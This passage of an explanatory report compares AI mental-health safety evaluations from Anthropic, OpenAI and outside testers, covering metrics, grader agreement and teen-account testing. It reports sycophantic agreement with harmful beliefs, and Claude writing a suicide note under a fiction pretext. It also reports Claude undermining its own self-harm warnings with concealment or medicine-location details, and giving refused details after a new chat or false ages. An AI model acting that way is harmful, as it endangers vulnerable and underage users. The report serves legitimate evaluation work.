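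*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises Anthropic for disclosing the decline quietly, below a reassuring headline. It calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic made the model look better than the evidence shows. However, the system card's opening summary mentions the decline, so Anthropic hardly hid it. The criticism has more force for developers, who don't get the Claude.ai system prompt and so can't rely on that fix. Simula also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

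OpenAI reported large improvements in autumn 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card sensitive conversations* compares ChatGPT's default model in August with the version launched on 3 October. Each score is the share of replies that didn't break OpenAI's policy.

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
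| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The mental health test covers severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania. This test and the emotional reliance test were new, and the August model did worst on them, which suggests that developers find some failures only after they start measuring them. The gains on self-harm were smaller, and the October model still broke the policy in 11% of replies to requests for instructions. OpenAI warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

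### Why nobody can rank the companies

Anthropic's 94% and OpenAI's 0.933 are not directly comparable, because each company chooses its own cases, writes its own definition of a good reply and picks its own grader, usually another language model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* uses a metric called "not_unsafe", which measures only whether a reply avoids content that the policy forbids, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing every message. That model would lose points on Anthropic's conversation score. A company can also raise its score without changing its model by choosing easier test cases, or lower it by looking harder for failures.

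Even one company's figures for the same model can differ, depending on what they measure. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* quotes OpenAI's announcement of the October update, in which compliance on suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91%. The addendum reports rises from 87.4% to 93.3% for stated intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for instructions. The announcement measured whether replies showed the behaviour OpenAI wanted, while the addendum measured whether they avoided what it forbids. Someone could therefore quote 87% to make the August model look good, or the rise from 77% to stress the improvement.

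Comparisons within one company's table are more reliable, since the cases and the grader are the same. To compare companies, outside researchers would have to give each product the same conversations and have the same people grade the replies without knowing which product each came from.

### How far clinicians agree

Clinicians don't agree enough on what a good reply is to provide a common standard. In the ratings behind OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, two experts judging the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

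Two people answering at random would agree on half of these yes-or-no judgements, so the experts did much better than chance, though by less than the percentages suggest. If each reply has a right classification and clinicians make errors independently and at the same rate, agreement of 71% to 77% would mean that a single clinician is right about 82% to 87% of the time. A model's score of 91% therefore measures how well it follows OpenAI's written guide, and doesn't mean that 91% of clinicians would approve of its replies.

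Some of the disagreement is probably about values rather than errors. One clinician may want the assistant to give the man a crisis number in its first sentence, while another thinks he would then stop reading. More training in the guide would make clinicians' ratings more consistent, but showing which of them was right about the man would take evidence about what users do after each kind of reply. None of these scores includes that evidence.

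### Recovering from a bad start

Anthropic also tests whether a model can correct course in a conversation that has already gone wrong. It takes conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through the feedback button, and has a newer model continue them from the middle. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own, so it has to depart from what it seems to have written. In December 2025, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

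The models scored far lower when Anthropic ran the same kind of test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. The scores are low partly because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations and didn't select the ones in which Claude had replied badly, so some may have needed no correction.

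Anthropic thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but in testing this could feel excessive to users. It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, which probably lowered that model's score.

Both sides of this trade-off could affect the man. If an assistant has agreed for several evenings that his family doesn't care, a warm model may keep agreeing because he seems comforted and a sudden objection would hurt. A model trained to push back may challenge him the first time he complains about his brother, when he only wanted to be heard. The contrast between the two tests also suggests that a model can learn to recover when suicide is the explicit subject and still fail to challenge a harmful belief about someone's family.

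### What outside testers found

Vendors' tests leave out much of what happens when a person uses the finished product over several days. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, covered more of this in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Claude. Between January and late February 2026, its testers used Claude's website and app through accounts that represented teenagers aged 13 to 17 but gave false ages. They rated the overall risk moderate and recommended that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support.

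Within a single conversation, Claude did well. When testers signalled a crisis, it showed crisis resources and kept to its limits even when they argued or changed the subject. It also took earlier signs of distress into account when a tester later asked for something that would have seemed harmless on its own.

Opening a new chat often removed this protection. Testers who had disclosed suicidal thoughts and been refused information about harmful substances could get a detailed answer by asking again in a new chat, even with Claude's memory turned on. OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced two months after the assessment, are meant to prevent this kind of failure in ChatGPT. The problem can't show up in Anthropic's high scores for single messages, because a question that shows no distress may well belong in the harmless set.

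Similarly, Claude wrote a realistic suicide note when a tester said it was for a story. A novelist may need such a note, so refusing all these requests would be over-refusal. But a suicidal person could use a finished note whatever reason they gave for wanting it, and the assistant could help a novelist with the scene without writing a note that someone could copy and leave behind.

The testers also repeatedly saw Claude give a clear warning followed by instructions that undermined it. It warned about self-harm and then explained how to hide the signs. It advised keeping medicines away from children and then listed where people usually store strong ones. A careful parent might find the list useful, but a teenager looking for medicine could use it too.

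Claude's age rule failed in much the same way as ChatGPT's age estimates. Claude often but not consistently asked testers their age, and starting a new chat cleared any suspicion that they were minors. Even with substantial evidence that it was talking to a teenager, it didn't stop the conversation or remove the user. Anthropic's policy is to review and close such accounts, but this may take longer than a chat, and a teenager in crisis can get a lot of answers in the meantime.

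The assessment best supports the claim that these failures could happen without any technical skill, since the testers used only tricks that a typical teenager might try. It doesn't provide failure rates, and the testers were looking for problems, so it can't show how often real teenagers would encounter these failures. It covered Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

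Common Sense Media also applied a different standard from the vendors. It objected that Claude asks follow-up questions in most exchanges, because it thinks a sensitive mental health conversation should lead quickly to human care. However, the clinicians who tested OLMo-2-32b counted an invitation to continue as good practice, and Anthropic gives Claude credit for clarifying questions. Common Sense Media praised Claude's firmness in making clear that it wouldn't keep engaging with a tester who described symptoms of serious psychosis and refused to get help. The same reply would have broken OpenAI's early 2025 rule never to "change or quit the conversation".
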